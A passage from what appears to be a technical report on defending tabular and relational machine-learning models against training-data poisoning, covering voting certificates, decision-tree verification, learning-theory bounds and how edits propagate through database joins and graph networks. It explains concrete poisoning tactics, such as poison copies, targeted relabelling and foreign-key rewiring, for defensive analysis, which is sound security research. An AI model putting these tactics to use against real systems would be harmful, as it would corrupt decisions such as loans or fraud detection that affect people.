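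Tabular foundation models resemble the forest in this respect, because one poison copy flipped more than half of their correct predictions in Alparslan's experiments. There seems to be no published certificate for them. However, partition-and-vote only requires that the same input always give the same output, so a bank could give the model 50 small tables, one at a time, and count the predictions. The bank would not have to train anything, and Alparslan notes that researchers consider these models particularly strong on small and medium-sized tables. It is not known how accurate the vote would be with 48 tuples in each table.

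### Splitting by attribute

Voting among models trained on separate groups of tuples offers no protection against an attacker who controls a whole column, because that attacker can change a cell in every group. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) therefore divides the columns instead of the tuples. Each model is trained on all the tuples and their labels but uses only its own group of attributes.

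Suppose the bank trains three 3-nearest-neighbour models on the loan table, one using income, one using debt and one using years in the job. All three predict "defaulted" for the applicant with an income of 34, a debt of 16 and two years in the job. An attacker then sets the income of everyone who repaid to 34 and the income of everyone who defaulted to 60. This attack defeated a decision tree that could use all the attributes, but here it changes only the income model's vote, and "defaulted" still wins by two votes to one.

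The formula for the certificate is the same as before, but it now counts attributes. With 50 groups of attributes and a vote of 34 to 16, the attacker can corrupt any eight attributes without changing the prediction. This holds even if they change every cell in those eight columns, which is 19,200 cells in a table of 2,400 tuples. It also holds if they change the same eight attributes in the target tuple.

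A certificate for attributes does not cover insertions or label changes. A poison copy adds a row to the training data of every model, so one copy can affect all the votes. The main version of the certificate also requires the labels to be correct. A bank that fears both attackers who change attributes and attackers who insert or relabel tuples therefore cannot use this certificate in place of one for tuples.

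Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method on two tables, with gradient-boosted trees as the models. The task is to predict a temperature to within 3 °C in *Weather* and a house price to within 15% in *Ames*. They count a prediction as correct if it falls within these limits, and they use the median of the models' predictions. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks (2022)* covers this conversion from regression to classification in detail. The median can move outside the limits only if enough individual predictions do, so the problem is again one of counting votes.

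| Dataset | Columns | Median certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 attribute | 85.3% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 attributes | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 1 attribute | 84.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 attributes | 65.5% |

Raising the number of certified attributes by three lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points on *Weather*, and raising it by two lowers accuracy by 19 points on *Ames*. The loss is large because a model can't use a relationship between two attributes if it receives only one of them. For example, it can't compare an applicant's debt with their income.

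A few attributes can contain millions of cells. *Weather* has more than three million training tuples, and 35.1% of the predictions had a certificate of at least seven attributes. For these predictions, an attacker could change up to 21 million cells without making the prediction wrong.

The method works best if many attributes carry similar information, so that most models can predict the label from their own attributes. The bank also has to keep columns that one attacker can change in the same model. If it turns one categorical attribute into several yes-or-no columns and distributes them among different models, an attacker who controls that attribute can change several votes. A supplier who delivers several columns can do the same if the bank splits them among models.

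### Nearest neighbours and bagging

A nearest-neighbour model already predicts by vote, so it doesn't need its training data to be split. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this vote provides a certificate against added, removed and modified tuples.

One can derive a simple version for two labels and an odd number of neighbours *k*. Whatever the attacker does to one tuple, at most one of the *k* neighbours changes. If *c* neighbours have the predicted label, the prediction therefore withstands any

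*c* − (*k* + 1)/2

edits. For the loan applicant, this gives a certificate of one edit with three neighbours, where the vote is unanimous, and also with five, where it is four to one. Both agree with the earlier result that two label changes are enough to change the prediction. The certificate allows for the most damaging type of edit, so it can be too cautious for others. With three neighbours, the prediction actually withstands two deletions.

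More neighbours allow much larger certificates. If 90 of 101 neighbours have the predicted label, the prediction withstands 39 replacements, which is 1.6% of a table of 2,400 tuples. Partition-and-vote with 50 parts can certify at most 12. Using more neighbours again reduces accuracy, because the model averages over the closest 4% of the table and a target that belongs to a smaller group will be outvoted. The bank also has to fix the scale of each attribute in advance, or one extreme tuple could change all the distances.

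Jia and colleagues report larger guarantees than the best earlier certificates, but they tested on images (MNIST and CIFAR-10).

#### Smaller samples for a forest

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the table and takes a majority vote, as a random forest does. Levine and Feizi describe a certificate for bagging that Jia, Cao and Gong published in the same year. The certificate depends on how many samples contain changed tuples. In an ordinary random forest, one changed tuple appears in about 63% of the samples and can affect more than half of the votes, so no certificate can be based on counting the affected votes.

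Smaller samples solve this problem. The following calculation is original and uses a simple bound. Suppose that each model draws only 48 tuples, with replacement, from a table of 2,400. If the attacker replaces *b* tuples, the share of samples that contain at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *b*/2,400)⁴⁸.

For *b* = 9 this is 16.5%. If 68% of all possible samples lead to the prediction "defaulted", the same share as 34 of 50 votes, at least 51.5% still do so after the attack. A tenth replacement could reduce the share to just under half, so the method certifies nine replacements. Partition-and-vote certifies only four, because there a replacement affects two separate parts, while here it affects only the samples containing one tuple.

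However, the bank cannot train a model on every possible sample, so it has to estimate the 68% from a limited number. With 1,000 models and a 1% chance of error, the certificate falls from nine to seven. Partition-and-vote has no such chance of error. Levine and Feizi also report that its median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were larger than those for bagging. Both methods should lose a similar amount of accuracy if the samples are as small as the parts.

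### Random noise in the labels

A defender can also limit the influence of individual labels by adding random noise to them. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), known as randomized smoothing, that covers only label changes. In principle, the defender changes each training label at random with a fixed probability *q*, trains a model, repeats this many times, and uses the models' most common prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues restricted the method to linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result without training all the models.

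The noise limits the attacker's effect because the defender would have changed some of the same labels anyway. With two possible labels, changing one label makes any given noisy table at most (1 − *q*)/*q* times as likely, so it cannot increase the rival label's share of the predictions by more than that factor.

Suppose *q* is 40%, which gives a factor of 1.5, and only 1% of the noisy tables lead to the rival label. After nine label changes, this share is at most 38%, but after ten it could be 58%, so the certificate is nine label changes. If *q* is only 10%, the factor is nine, and two label changes could raise the share to 81%. These are again original calculations with a simple bound. More noise makes each label change less effective, but a model trained on a table with 40% wrong labels will seldom make the same prediction 99% of the time.

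The published results are for images. Levine and Feizi report that randomized smoothing had an accuracy of less than 60% on MNIST, and that most images were not certified even against 200 label changes. Their voting method for label changes had an accuracy of 93.9% and a median certificate of 645 label changes. On CIFAR-10, the median certificates were 175 for smoothing and 392 for voting.

The certificates were much larger for the easier task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. Smoothing was 94.5% accurate and could certify images against changes to as many as 2,000 of the 13,007 labels, but at that level less than 70% of the images were both correctly classified and certified. A specialized form of Levine and Feizi's method certified 95.5% of the images against 5,952 label changes, almost half of the labels, presumably because the two digits form such distinct groups that a model needs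 the labels only to name them. A bank can't expect the same from loan data, because borrowers who repay and borrowers who default often look alike.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences (2026)* extends this kind of certificate by using general measures of the difference between two probability distributions, but it addresses backdoors, not attacks on an unaltered target.

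### Decision trees without a vote

All these methods require the bank to replace its learner or train it differently. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, certify the predictions of an ordinary decision tree. They consider every table made by removing up to *n* tuples. This also covers an attacker who has already inserted up to *n* tuples, because the clean table is then one of those smaller tables.

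We can check the result by hand for the loan table and a tree with a single split. With all eight tuples, only income separates the two labels perfectly. Deleting tuple 4 makes debt separate them perfectly too, and deleting either tuple 3 or tuple 7 does the same for years in the job. The tree could use any of these splits, but each predicts "defaulted" for the applicant, so no single deletion changes the prediction.

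Two deletions can be enough to change the prediction. Without tuples 5 and 6, a debt threshold of 22.5 separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, and the applicant's debt of 16 falls below it. Income still separates the two groups as well but gives the opposite prediction, so the result depends on how the learner chooses between equally good splits.

Larger tables have too many subsets to check one by one. Drews and colleagues' tool, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that replaces exact values with ranges:

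1. For each possible split, compute a range that contains its score for every table with up to *n* missing tuples.
2. Keep every split that could be the best for at least one of those tables.
3. Keep only the tuples that each of these splits would put on the target's side, and repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. Compute a range for each label's share of the final leaf. If one label's lowest share is above the highest share of every other label, the prediction is certified.

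In the paper's example, a leaf contains nine tuples, seven labeled "white". If up to two tuples are missing, the share of "white" is between 71% (five of seven) and 100%, so the prediction is always "white".

Drews and colleagues tested trees with up to four levels of splits on three small tables and two versions of the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7. They could certify some predictions on each dataset. On the tables, the four-level trees had an accuracy of 90% for iris flowers (120 training tuples), 80.7% for one set of breast tumours (664 tuples) and 94.7% for another (456 tuples). Certification doesn't reduce accuracy, because the learner stays the same. For a two-level tree with 97.6% accuracy on the digits, Antidote certified 38 of 100 predictions against 64 poisoned tuples, about 0.5% of the training data. These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average.

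Keeping every possible split separate makes the ranges narrower but needs more time and memory. On black-and-white digits, with three-level trees and 64 poisoned tuples, this version certified 52 predictions and took 32 seconds on average. Merging the splits took 0.7 seconds but certified only 15. Limiting the depth also matters, because in a fully grown tree a poison copy has its own leaf, so removing that one tuple is usually enough to change the target's prediction.

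The bank can also use partition-and-vote on a table that may already be poisoned, without needing a clean copy of its data. If the vote on the bank's table is certified against eight insertions or deletions, and the attacker made no more than eight, the clean table would have led to the same prediction.

### Certified but wrong, uncertified but safe

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction will not change, even if it is wrong. If 34 of 50 models wrongly predict "repaid", the certificate is as large as it would be if that prediction were correct, and the attacker does not need to poison anything. In the *creditcard* example, at least 46 of the 50 models would predict the common class for a target of the rarer class, which certifies the wrong label against at least 20 insertions or deletions.

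For this reason, Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test tuples whose predictions are both correct and certified. Computing it requires the true labels of the test tuples. When the bank assesses a new applicant, it knows the size of the certificate but not whether the prediction is right.

A tuple may be safe even when a method fails to certify it, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an attack. A vote of 26 to 24 has a certificate of zero if ties go to the runner-up, because one changed vote would change the result. But there may be no single insertion or deletion that changes the vote of any of the 26 models. In software verification, a method is sound if all its guarantees are true, and complete if it finds every true guarantee. Partition-and-vote and Antidote are sound but not complete. Antidote can also fail because it runs out of memory or reaches its one-hour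 time limit.

Some learners allow more definite answers. For Naive Bayes without smoothing, the greedy algorithm gives the exact number of cell changes an attack needs, so every smaller budget is certified as too small and every larger one is enough. For linear models, the solver that Sosnin and colleagues use searches for attacks and certificates at the same time. The worst possible damage lies between the damage from the strongest attack it finds and the lowest upper bound it proves. That bound is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time.

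## How large a budget can any learner withstand as the table grows?

A certificate covers one prediction from one table. Learning theory addresses the more general question of whether any learner can keep most of its predictions correct as both the table and the attacker's budget grow. This depends mainly on the share of the table that the attacker can change. In many problems, a suitable learner can protect almost every target if that share shrinks towards zero, but some targets can remain vulnerable if it stays fixed, however much data the bank collects.

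### Learnability under attack

Gao and colleagues adapt the standard definition of learnability. The attack works as before, with a budget of *b* replaced tuples, but the *n* clean tuples and the target now come at random from the same population. The error under attack is the share of targets for which some attack within the budget causes a wrong prediction. A problem is learnable under attack if some learner can bring this share as close to zero as one likes, with high probability, once the table is large enough.

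In this definition, each target gets its own attack. An error under attack of 90% means that for nine in ten applicants, the attacker could get that applicant misclassified, but each may require a different poisoned table. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that one set of changes may be unable to affect several targets at once, so adding up separate attacks can overestimate what an attacker who wants many errors could achieve.

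The results differ for perfectly learnable and noisy problems. A problem is perfectly learnable for a family of classifiers, such as the linear ones, if some member of the family classifies the whole population correctly. Otherwise it is noisy. Loan data are usually noisy, because one borrower can repay while another with an identical record defaults.

The results also depend on the family's VC dimension, *V*, which measures how flexible it is. *V* is the largest number of tuples, with suitably chosen attribute values, that the family can label in every possible way. With two attributes, straight lines can produce all eight labellings of three such tuples but never all 16 labellings of four, so *V* is 3. For linear classifiers with an intercept, *V* is the number of attributes plus one, which gives 4 for the loan table. Decision trees of unlimited depth can reproduce any labelling of any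 number of distinct tuples, so their VC dimension is infinite.

### Training on a small random sample

For perfectly learnable problems, Gao and colleagues prove that learning remains possible if the budget grows more slowly than the table, for example as the square root of the number of tuples. One of their proofs uses a simple learner, in which the bank trains an ordinary model on *k* tuples drawn at random and ignores the rest.

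If the attacker has replaced *b* of the *n* tuples, the sample contains *kb*/*n* replaced tuples on average, so the chance that it contains any is at most *kb*/*n*. Gao and colleagues choose *k* = √(*n*/*b*), which makes this chance at most

*kb*/*n* = √(*b*/*n*).

If the sample contains no replaced tuple, the model is the same as it would have been without the attack.

With 10,000 tuples and a budget of four, the bank trains on 50 tuples and has at most a 2% chance of drawing a poisoned one. If the budget grows with the square root of the table, the attacker can replace 40 tuples in a table of a million. The bank then trains on 158 tuples, and the chance falls to 0.6%. As the table grows, the model becomes more accurate and is less likely to train on a poisoned tuple.

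If the attacker can always replace 1% of the table, the sample has ten tuples and a 10% chance of containing poison, whether the table has 10,000 tuples or ten million. A larger sample would make the model more accurate but also be more likely to contain poison. A sample of 100 tuples would contain one poisoned tuple on average.

A linear SVM's error under attack is at most its error when trained on clean tuples plus the chance of drawing poison. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) quotes a classic result for the first part: if a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly, an SVM trained on *k* clean tuples misclassifies on average at most *V*/(*k* + 1) of new tuples. With three attributes, *V* is 4, so the bound for 50 tuples is 7.8%. Adding a 2% chance of drawing poison gives an error under attack of less than 10%. With ten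 tuples and a 10% chance, the total could be as high as 46%.

The argument fails if the attacker knows which tuples the bank will draw, because they can put all four changes into the sample. For this stronger attacker, Gao and colleagues use partition-and-vote. In the simplest version of their proof, the attacker overwrites tuples without changing their order, and the bank cuts the table into √(*nb*) consecutive parts. In the example, that makes 200 parts of 50 tuples, and four replacements affect at most four of the 200 votes. The bank doesn't need to keep anything secret, and it also gets certificates. However, a vote among linear classifiers is generally not a linear classifier, so the bank can no longer explain its decisions with one set of weights.

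### A fixed share of the table

If the budget is a fixed share of the table, the outcome can be far worse. Gao and colleagues construct a population for which an attacker can drive the error under attack towards 100%, even if that share is tiny.

The population has three attributes, and its tuples lie on two circles of equal size, one directly above the other. Tuples on the upper circle all have one label, and those on the lower circle all have the other. A horizontal plane midway between the circles separates the labels perfectly.

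Suppose the target lies on the upper circle and the attacker can change 1% of the table. The attacker changes the labels on a short arc around the target and on the arc opposite it on the lower circle. The two arcs hold about 0.67% of the tuples, so the attack usually stays within the budget. A tilted plane through the same midpoint now separates the table perfectly under the new labels, but puts the target on the wrong side.

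The poisoned table looks exactly like a clean table from a different population, in which the tuples on those arcs have the other label. A learner that is accurate on every clean table has to learn this population too. For example, a linear classifier that still classified the target correctly would be wrong about at least half of each arc, or 0.33% of the tuples. The attack works once the table is large enough for the learner's error to fall below that level. The attacker can target any tuple by moving the arcs. The proof also covers learners that return other kinds of classifiers, but the attacker must then shift the arcs by a random amount so that the target isn't always in the middle.

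The two circles are artificial, but the limit also applies to tuples spread evenly over a sphere. Gao and colleagues show that learners restricted to linear classifiers through the sphere's centre can withstand poisoning only if the budget grows more slowly than *n*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of attributes. So if the number of attributes grows with the table, these learners can fail even as the share of changed tuples shrinks.

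### Why the error need not reach 100%

Hanneke and colleagues found that when a fixed share *η* = *b*/*n* of the tuples is replaced, the best achievable error in perfectly learnable problems is proportional to *Vη*. They prove that some learner has an error of at most 42*Vη* under attack for any table with at least 1/*η* tuples. With three attributes and 0.1% of the tuples replaced, this bound is about 17%, far below the 100% error in the example of the two circles.

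The two results are compatible because the impossibility proof applies only to learners whose error on clean data goes to zero as the table grows. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues lacks this property because it uses partition-and-vote with only about 1/(7*η*) tuples in each part, however large the table is. For *η* = 0.1%, that is about 143 tuples.

On the two circles, an attacker with this budget relabels about 0.067% of the tuples, so a part of 143 tuples contains 0.1 relabelled ones on average. Most of the models are therefore trained without any relabelled tuples and keep the correct boundary. The drawback for the bank is that each model can misclassify up to 2.8% of new tuples, even if nobody attacks and the table has a billion tuples.

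The upper bound follows from a short argument:

1. The bank divides the table into about 7*ηn* parts, so *ηn* replacements can change at most a sixth of the votes.
2. If the vote on a target is wrong after the attack, more than a sixth of the models must have been wrong about that target before it.
3. If each model is wrong about a share *ε* of targets on average, at most 6*ε* of the targets can have that many wrong models.
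4. For a suitable learner trained on 1/(7*η*) tuples, *ε* is at most 7*Vη*, which gives 42*Vη*.

Hanneke and colleagues use rare groups to show that no learner can do much better. For example, almost all applicants might belong to one common type and the rest to *V* − 1 rare types, each making up *η*/2 of all applicants. Members of a type have the same attribute values and label, and one type's label gives no information about the others' labels.

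In a table of 10,000 tuples with a budget of ten, each rare type has five tuples on average. If the target belongs to a rare type, the attacker can usually relabel every tuple of that type. The table then contains no reliable information about the target's label, so any learner can only guess, even if it hides its random choices from the attacker. The number of rare types grows with *V* and their size grows with *η*, so the unavoidable error grows with both. The proven minimum for this error is the smaller of *Vη*/32 and 1%.

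### Noisy problems and the role of randomness

In a noisy problem, even the best classifier in the family makes mistakes, so researchers measure the excess error, which is the learner's error under attack minus the best classifier's ordinary error. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the lowest possible excess error is about √(*Vη*), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the attacker's share *η* by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this error by a factor of only about 10, compared with about 100 in a perfectly learnable problem.

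More data doesn't remove this error if the attacker's share of the training tuples stays the same. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that for any learner there is a single population on which an excess error of this size keeps recurring as the table grows.

Comparing both rates with learning from a small clean table helps explain them. The following table leaves out constants and logarithms.

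| Problem | Clean table of *s* tuples | Any larger table with a share *η* replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly learnable (error) | *V*/*s* | *Vη* |
| Noisy (excess error) | √(*V*/*s*) | √(*Vη*) |

The columns match if *s* = 1/*η*. So in the worst case, a table in which the attacker can replace one tuple in 1,000 is roughly as useful as 1,000 clean tuples, even if it contains a million.

#### Why a predictable learner fails

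Partition-and-vote with fixed parts makes no random choices and achieves the best possible rate for perfectly learnable problems. For noisy problems, no learner without random choices can reach the rate in the table. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a problem in which every tuple has the same attribute values and only the labels vary, like coin tosses.

Suppose a bank has records of a million such borrowers, each of whom had a 50% chance of repaying. No classifier can be right about more than half of new borrowers. The attacker sees the target's true label and can change 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of the table. The following figures are original calculations.

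- If the bank predicts the majority label of the whole table, the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. The number of borrowers who repaid is usually within 1,000 of half a million, so 1,000 label changes are enough to give the wrong label the majority.
- If the bank draws 1,001 labels at random and predicts their majority, the error rises from 50% to only about 52.5%. The sample contains one changed label on average, and a single label seldom decides the majority.

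Switching to another learner that makes no random choices would not protect the bank. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every such learner, there is some probability of repayment at which a budget of √*n* label changes, up to a logarithmic factor, drives the error close to 100%. This budget grows more slowly than the table, and a suitable learner could withstand it in a perfectly learnable problem.

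#### Random but not secret

Sampling 1,001 labels protects the bank only if the attacker doesn't know which labels the bank will sample. An attacker who knew could change only labels in the sample, and about 32 changes would succeed about 98% of the time. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the bank can do without this secrecy, because any learner that relies on secret random choices can be turned into one that performs at least as well when the attacker knows its random choices.

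In the example, the bank would compute the share of all possible samples of 1,001 labels that have a "repaid" majority. It would then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and predict "repaid" if the number is below that share. The attacker may know the number. But 1,000 label changes can move the share by only about 2.5 percentage points, say from 50% to 52.5%, so they change the prediction only if the number falls in that range. The proof assumes the population was already fixed when the bank drew the number.

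For more general problems, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* uses a learner that picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's error rate on the table. Replacing a share *η* of the tuples changes any classifier's error rate by at most *η*, so no probability can change much. With 1,000 candidate classifiers and one tuple in 10,000 replaced, for example, each probability changes by at most about 5% of its value. Differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, uses the same mechanism.

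### The lethal dose conjecture

The rates so far are averages over all targets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each target separately. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs at least *s* clean tuples to predict a certain target accurately. According to the conjecture, no defence can guarantee an accurate prediction from a table of *n* tuples if the attacker can poison more than a constant multiple of *n*/*s* of them.

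If an applicant's prediction requires 48 clean tuples, a bank with 2,400 tuples could tolerate at most about 50 poisoned ones. The limit would be about 240 for a typical applicant who requires only ten, and about two for an unusual applicant who requires 1,200. The conjecture connects a target's vulnerability to how hard the target is to learn, which a bank may find easier to estimate than the effect of every possible attack.

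It would also mean that no defence could improve on partition-and-vote by more than a constant factor. With 50 parts of 48 tuples each, a unanimous vote withstands about 25 insertions or deletions, which is half of *n*/*s*.

According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, the conjecture has been proved only for special cases. These are instance memorization, where the learner must remember each label separately, and bijection uncovering, where it must discover a one-to-one matching between inputs and labels. The general rates agree with the conjecture, since a table with a share *η* of poisoned tuples is about as useful to a learner as 1/*η* clean tuples. But these rates describe the worst population for each family of classifiers, so they don't prove a limit for every individual target.

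### What the bounds leave out

The constants are too loose for the bounds to be useful on tables of ordinary size. With ten attributes, 2,400 tuples and five replacements, the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues put the best achievable worst-case error between 0.07% and 96%. They did not try to optimize the constants, and some improvement is easy. A vote is wrong only if at least half of the models are wrong, so at least a third, rather than a sixth, must have been wrong before the attack. This halves the upper bound to 48%, which is still too high to be useful.

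The gap is even wider for noisy problems. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* gives an upper bound of 36√(*Vη*) × log(*e*/(*Vη*)). With three attributes, this falls below 100% only if the attacker can replace fewer than about one tuple in 900,000. The matching lower bound is √(*Vη*)/36, or 0.18% if one tuple in 1,000 is replaced. The rates therefore describe how the error changes with the attacker's share and the number of attributes, but a bank can't use them to predict its own error.

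Partition-and-vote takes little more computing time than training the models, but the learner for noisy problems must first list one classifier for every way the family can label a small random sample. With ten attributes and *η* = 0.1%, the sample has 52 tuples, and linear classifiers can label them in about 33 billion ways. The proof shows that the learner exists but gives no practical way to run it.

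The bounds also don't cover the learners that banks use, trained in the usual way on the whole table. But the first three steps of the argument for partition-and-vote apply to any learner, including CatBoost or a random forest, and to noisy problems. A bank that expects at most five replacements among 2,400 tuples could train each model on about 69 tuples. If such a model misclassifies 5% of applicants without an attack, the vote misclassifies at most 30% of them under attack, or 15% with the tighter calculation.

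One poison copy almost always defeats a fully grown random forest trained on the whole table, however large the table is. But if the problem is perfectly learnable and has a finite VC dimension, some learner can withstand a budget of one tuple, because that tuple's share of the table goes to zero as the table grows. For example, if a linear classifier can separate the labels in a table of 2,400 tuples with three attributes, a vote among seven SVMs, each trained on about 343 tuples, has an average error of at most 7% when the attacker replaces one tuple.

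## What changes when the training data come from several linked tables?

Most companies spread their data over several linked tables, and a model may need information from more than one of them. To detect card fraud, for example, a bank's model might need both a table of merchants and a table of their transactions.

| Merchant ID | Years registered | Sales channel |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9 | shop |
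| M2 | 1 | online |

| Transaction ID | Merchant ID | Amount (euros) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | M1 | 40 | genuine |
| T2 | M1 | 220 | genuine |
| T3 | M2 | 207 | fraudulent |

*REDELEX* (2025) defines a primary key as a minimal set of attributes whose values uniquely identify each tuple. In the merchants table, the primary key is the merchant ID. A foreign key refers to the primary key of another table. The merchant ID in the transactions table is a foreign key, and both T1 and T2 refer to M1.

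A join adds a merchant's attributes to every transaction that refers to that merchant. T2 becomes a tuple with an amount of 220, nine years of registration, the channel "shop" and the label "genuine". The bank can then train a random forest, or any other learner that needs a single table, on the joined tuples. The attacker edits the tables before the join, so one changed cell can alter many cells of the training table.

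### One edit before the join, many after it

Suppose the bank has 2,400 labelled transactions, and 60 of them refer to M1. If the attacker changes M1's years of registration from nine to one, the join copies the false value into 60 training tuples, or 2.5% of the table. Longer chains of references multiply the effect. If each merchant refers to a payment provider, and one provider serves 40 merchants with 60 transactions each, changing one cell in that provider's tuple alters all 2,400 training tuples.

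Suppose the three transactions above are the training data, and the target is a fraudulent payment of 215 euros to a third merchant, which has been registered for one year. The model compares tuples by amount and years of registration, then copies the label of the nearest one. It correctly predicts "fraudulent" because T3 is at distance 8 and T2 is at 9.4. After the change to M1, T2 is at distance 5, so the prediction becomes "genuine".

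Changing a foreign key can instead alter many cells of a single joined tuple. If the attacker changes T2's foreign key from M1 to M2, T2 takes on all of M2's attribute values in the join. If the merchants table has 20 attributes, this one changed cell can alter 20 cells of the joined tuple.

Which edit is more dangerous depends on the learner. Naive Bayes uses only the totals in each column, so it is more exposed to changes in a merchant's attributes. In one example, an attacker needed 16 cell changes in one column. If that column came from the merchants table and those 16 tuples were the only ones that referred to the same merchant, one change would be enough. A fully grown random forest is more exposed to a redirected reference. If a transaction already has the target's amount and the wrong label, redirecting it to the target's merchant creates a poison copy.

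#### Certificates in the wrong unit

Editing one row of a linked table can change several joined tuples, so a certificate that counts joined tuples can cover fewer database edits. If at most *m* training tuples refer to any one merchant, a certificate against *k* replaced tuples covers only ⌊*k*/*m*⌋ changed merchants. With *m* = 60, a certificate against 39 replacements covers none.

Partition-and-vote trains a separate model on each part of the table. If the bank assigns joined tuples to 50 parts by hashing all their values, M1's 60 transactions start in about 35 different parts. The edit changes their hashes, so they move to new parts. By this report's own calculation, about 46 of the 50 models would train on different data.

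The bank can avoid this by hashing only the merchant ID. All of M1's transactions then go into the same part, so a change to M1's attributes affects one vote. A redirected transaction leaves one part and enters another, so it can affect two votes. But this works for only one foreign key at a time. If transactions also refer to customers, changing the attributes of a customer who bought from 30 merchants can still affect up to 30 parts.

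Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate for changed attributes suits merchant edits better, because a change to M1's years of registration counts as only one changed attribute. Redirecting a transaction counts as changing every attribute that comes from the merchants table.

Joins also make it harder to keep the target unaltered. If the target transaction refers to M1 and the bank joins the tables again when it makes the prediction, the edit to M1 changes the attribute values that the model receives for the target, even though the attacker never edited the target's own tuple. A certificate that assumes an unaltered target therefore covers only edits to merchants that the target does not refer to, unless the bank reads the target's merchant from a clean copy.

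### Edits that the database rejects

Linked tables also restrict the attacker, because the software that manages a database checks every edit against a set of rules:

- **Types and permitted values.** A column of whole numbers rejects 34.01, and a column with a fixed list of categories rejects a new one.
- **Primary keys.** The attacker cannot insert a second merchant with the ID M1.
- **Foreign keys.** Every transaction must refer to an existing merchant. To attach one to an invented merchant, the attacker has to insert the merchant first.
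- **Functional dependencies.** One value can determine another. In the example of *Is Fixing Schema Graphs Necessary?* (2026), each review belongs to exactly one user, so a second user for the same review would break the rule.

Foreign keys also affect deletions. Depending on its settings, the database either blocks the deletion of M1 while transactions refer to it or deletes the 60 transactions along with it. In the second case, the attacker removes 61 tuples with one command.

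If the bank stores the joined table, functional dependencies can force the attacker to change many more cells. A merchant ID determines the merchant's years of registration, so all 60 copies of M1's value must match, and an attacker who changes one must change the other 59 as well. In a separate merchants table, the value occurs only once. Database designers split tables in this way to prevent contradictions, but the split also reduces the number of cells the attacker must change from 60 to one.

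*CaFA* (2025) uses more complicated rules called denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values, such as a transaction dated before the merchant's registration. The method can learn these rules from data, as hard rules that every tuple must obey or as soft rules that allow a small rate of violations. CaFA changes tuples at prediction time, but a bank could check its training data against such rules. If the bank learned soft rules from a table that was already poisoned, a few poisoned tuples might fall within the permitted rate.

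Attack research often leaves out such rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that only 13 of the 53 studies it reviewed addressed all three kinds of constraint it looked for: which attributes can change, what structure a tuple must have and how attributes relate to one another. Success rates from the other studies may count attacks that rely on edits a real database would reject.

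These rules cannot detect a false but plausible value. A registration of one year instead of nine has the right type and violates no key constraint, so the database accepts it. The database also accepts a transaction that refers to the wrong merchant, as long as that merchant exists.

### How an edit travels through a graph

Relational deep learning avoids the join by training a model on the linked tables directly. Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues, in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, describe how such models turn records and links into one large numerical expression with many learned parameters. The usual model is a graph neural network, which works roughly as follows:

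1. Every tuple becomes a node and starts with a list of numbers that represents its attribute values.
2. Every reference from a foreign key to a primary key becomes an edge. Different foreign keys give different types of edge.
3. In each layer of the network, every node combines its own list with those of its neighbours, for example by averaging them and applying learned weights.
4. After the last layer, the model predicts a label from the target node's list.

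Each layer lets information travel one link further. With three layers, the prediction for a transaction can depend on its merchant, the merchant's other transactions and the customers who made them. An attacker could therefore influence the prediction by changing the record of a customer who has no direct link to that transaction.

Averaging weakens an edit that passes through a node with many neighbours. If merchant M1 has 60 transactions and the attacker raises the amount of one by 6,000 euros, their average rises by 100 euros. For a merchant with two transactions, the average would rise by 3,000 euros. An edit to the merchant itself reaches each of its transactions without being averaged with other merchants' values, because a transaction has only one merchant.

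Dongmo and Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, turn this into a bound for fraud detectors on graphs with several types of edge. If a node has *d* neighbours through one type of edge, adding another moves their average by at most 1/(*d* + 1) of the distance between the old average and the new neighbour. A node with no neighbours of that type is the most vulnerable, because the added neighbour becomes the entire average. One remedy they analyse is to ignore a type of edge for nodes that have too few of them, but this helps only if the attacker cannot add enough edges to pass the threshold.

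These experiments show how much accuracy a detector can lose by relying on links. In 58 of 90 settings on six graphs, attacks made a detector trained on clean data less accurate than the same learner without the graph. The attacker edits the graph after training, so the experiments do not measure poisoning.

Some detectors connect two records directly if they share an entity, such as two transactions at the same merchant. One database edit then changes many edges. If T2 moves from M1 to a merchant with 80 other transactions, it loses 59 edges and gains 80. A certificate against 100 changed edges would not cover this edit, which changes one cell but 139 edges. Dongmo and Ninyim include edits of this kind, which reassign an entity and rebuild all the resulting edges at once.

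In a graph, an edit can affect the target's classification at two times. During training, it can change the weights the network learns, which is poisoning in the usual sense. At prediction time, it can change the neighbours the network reads from. If the bank uses the same database for training and prediction, the attacker benefits from both effects, and an experiment has to separate them to show which one caused a flip. Retraining on the edited database and then predicting from the clean one would isolate the effect of poisoning.

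### Rewiring foreign keys

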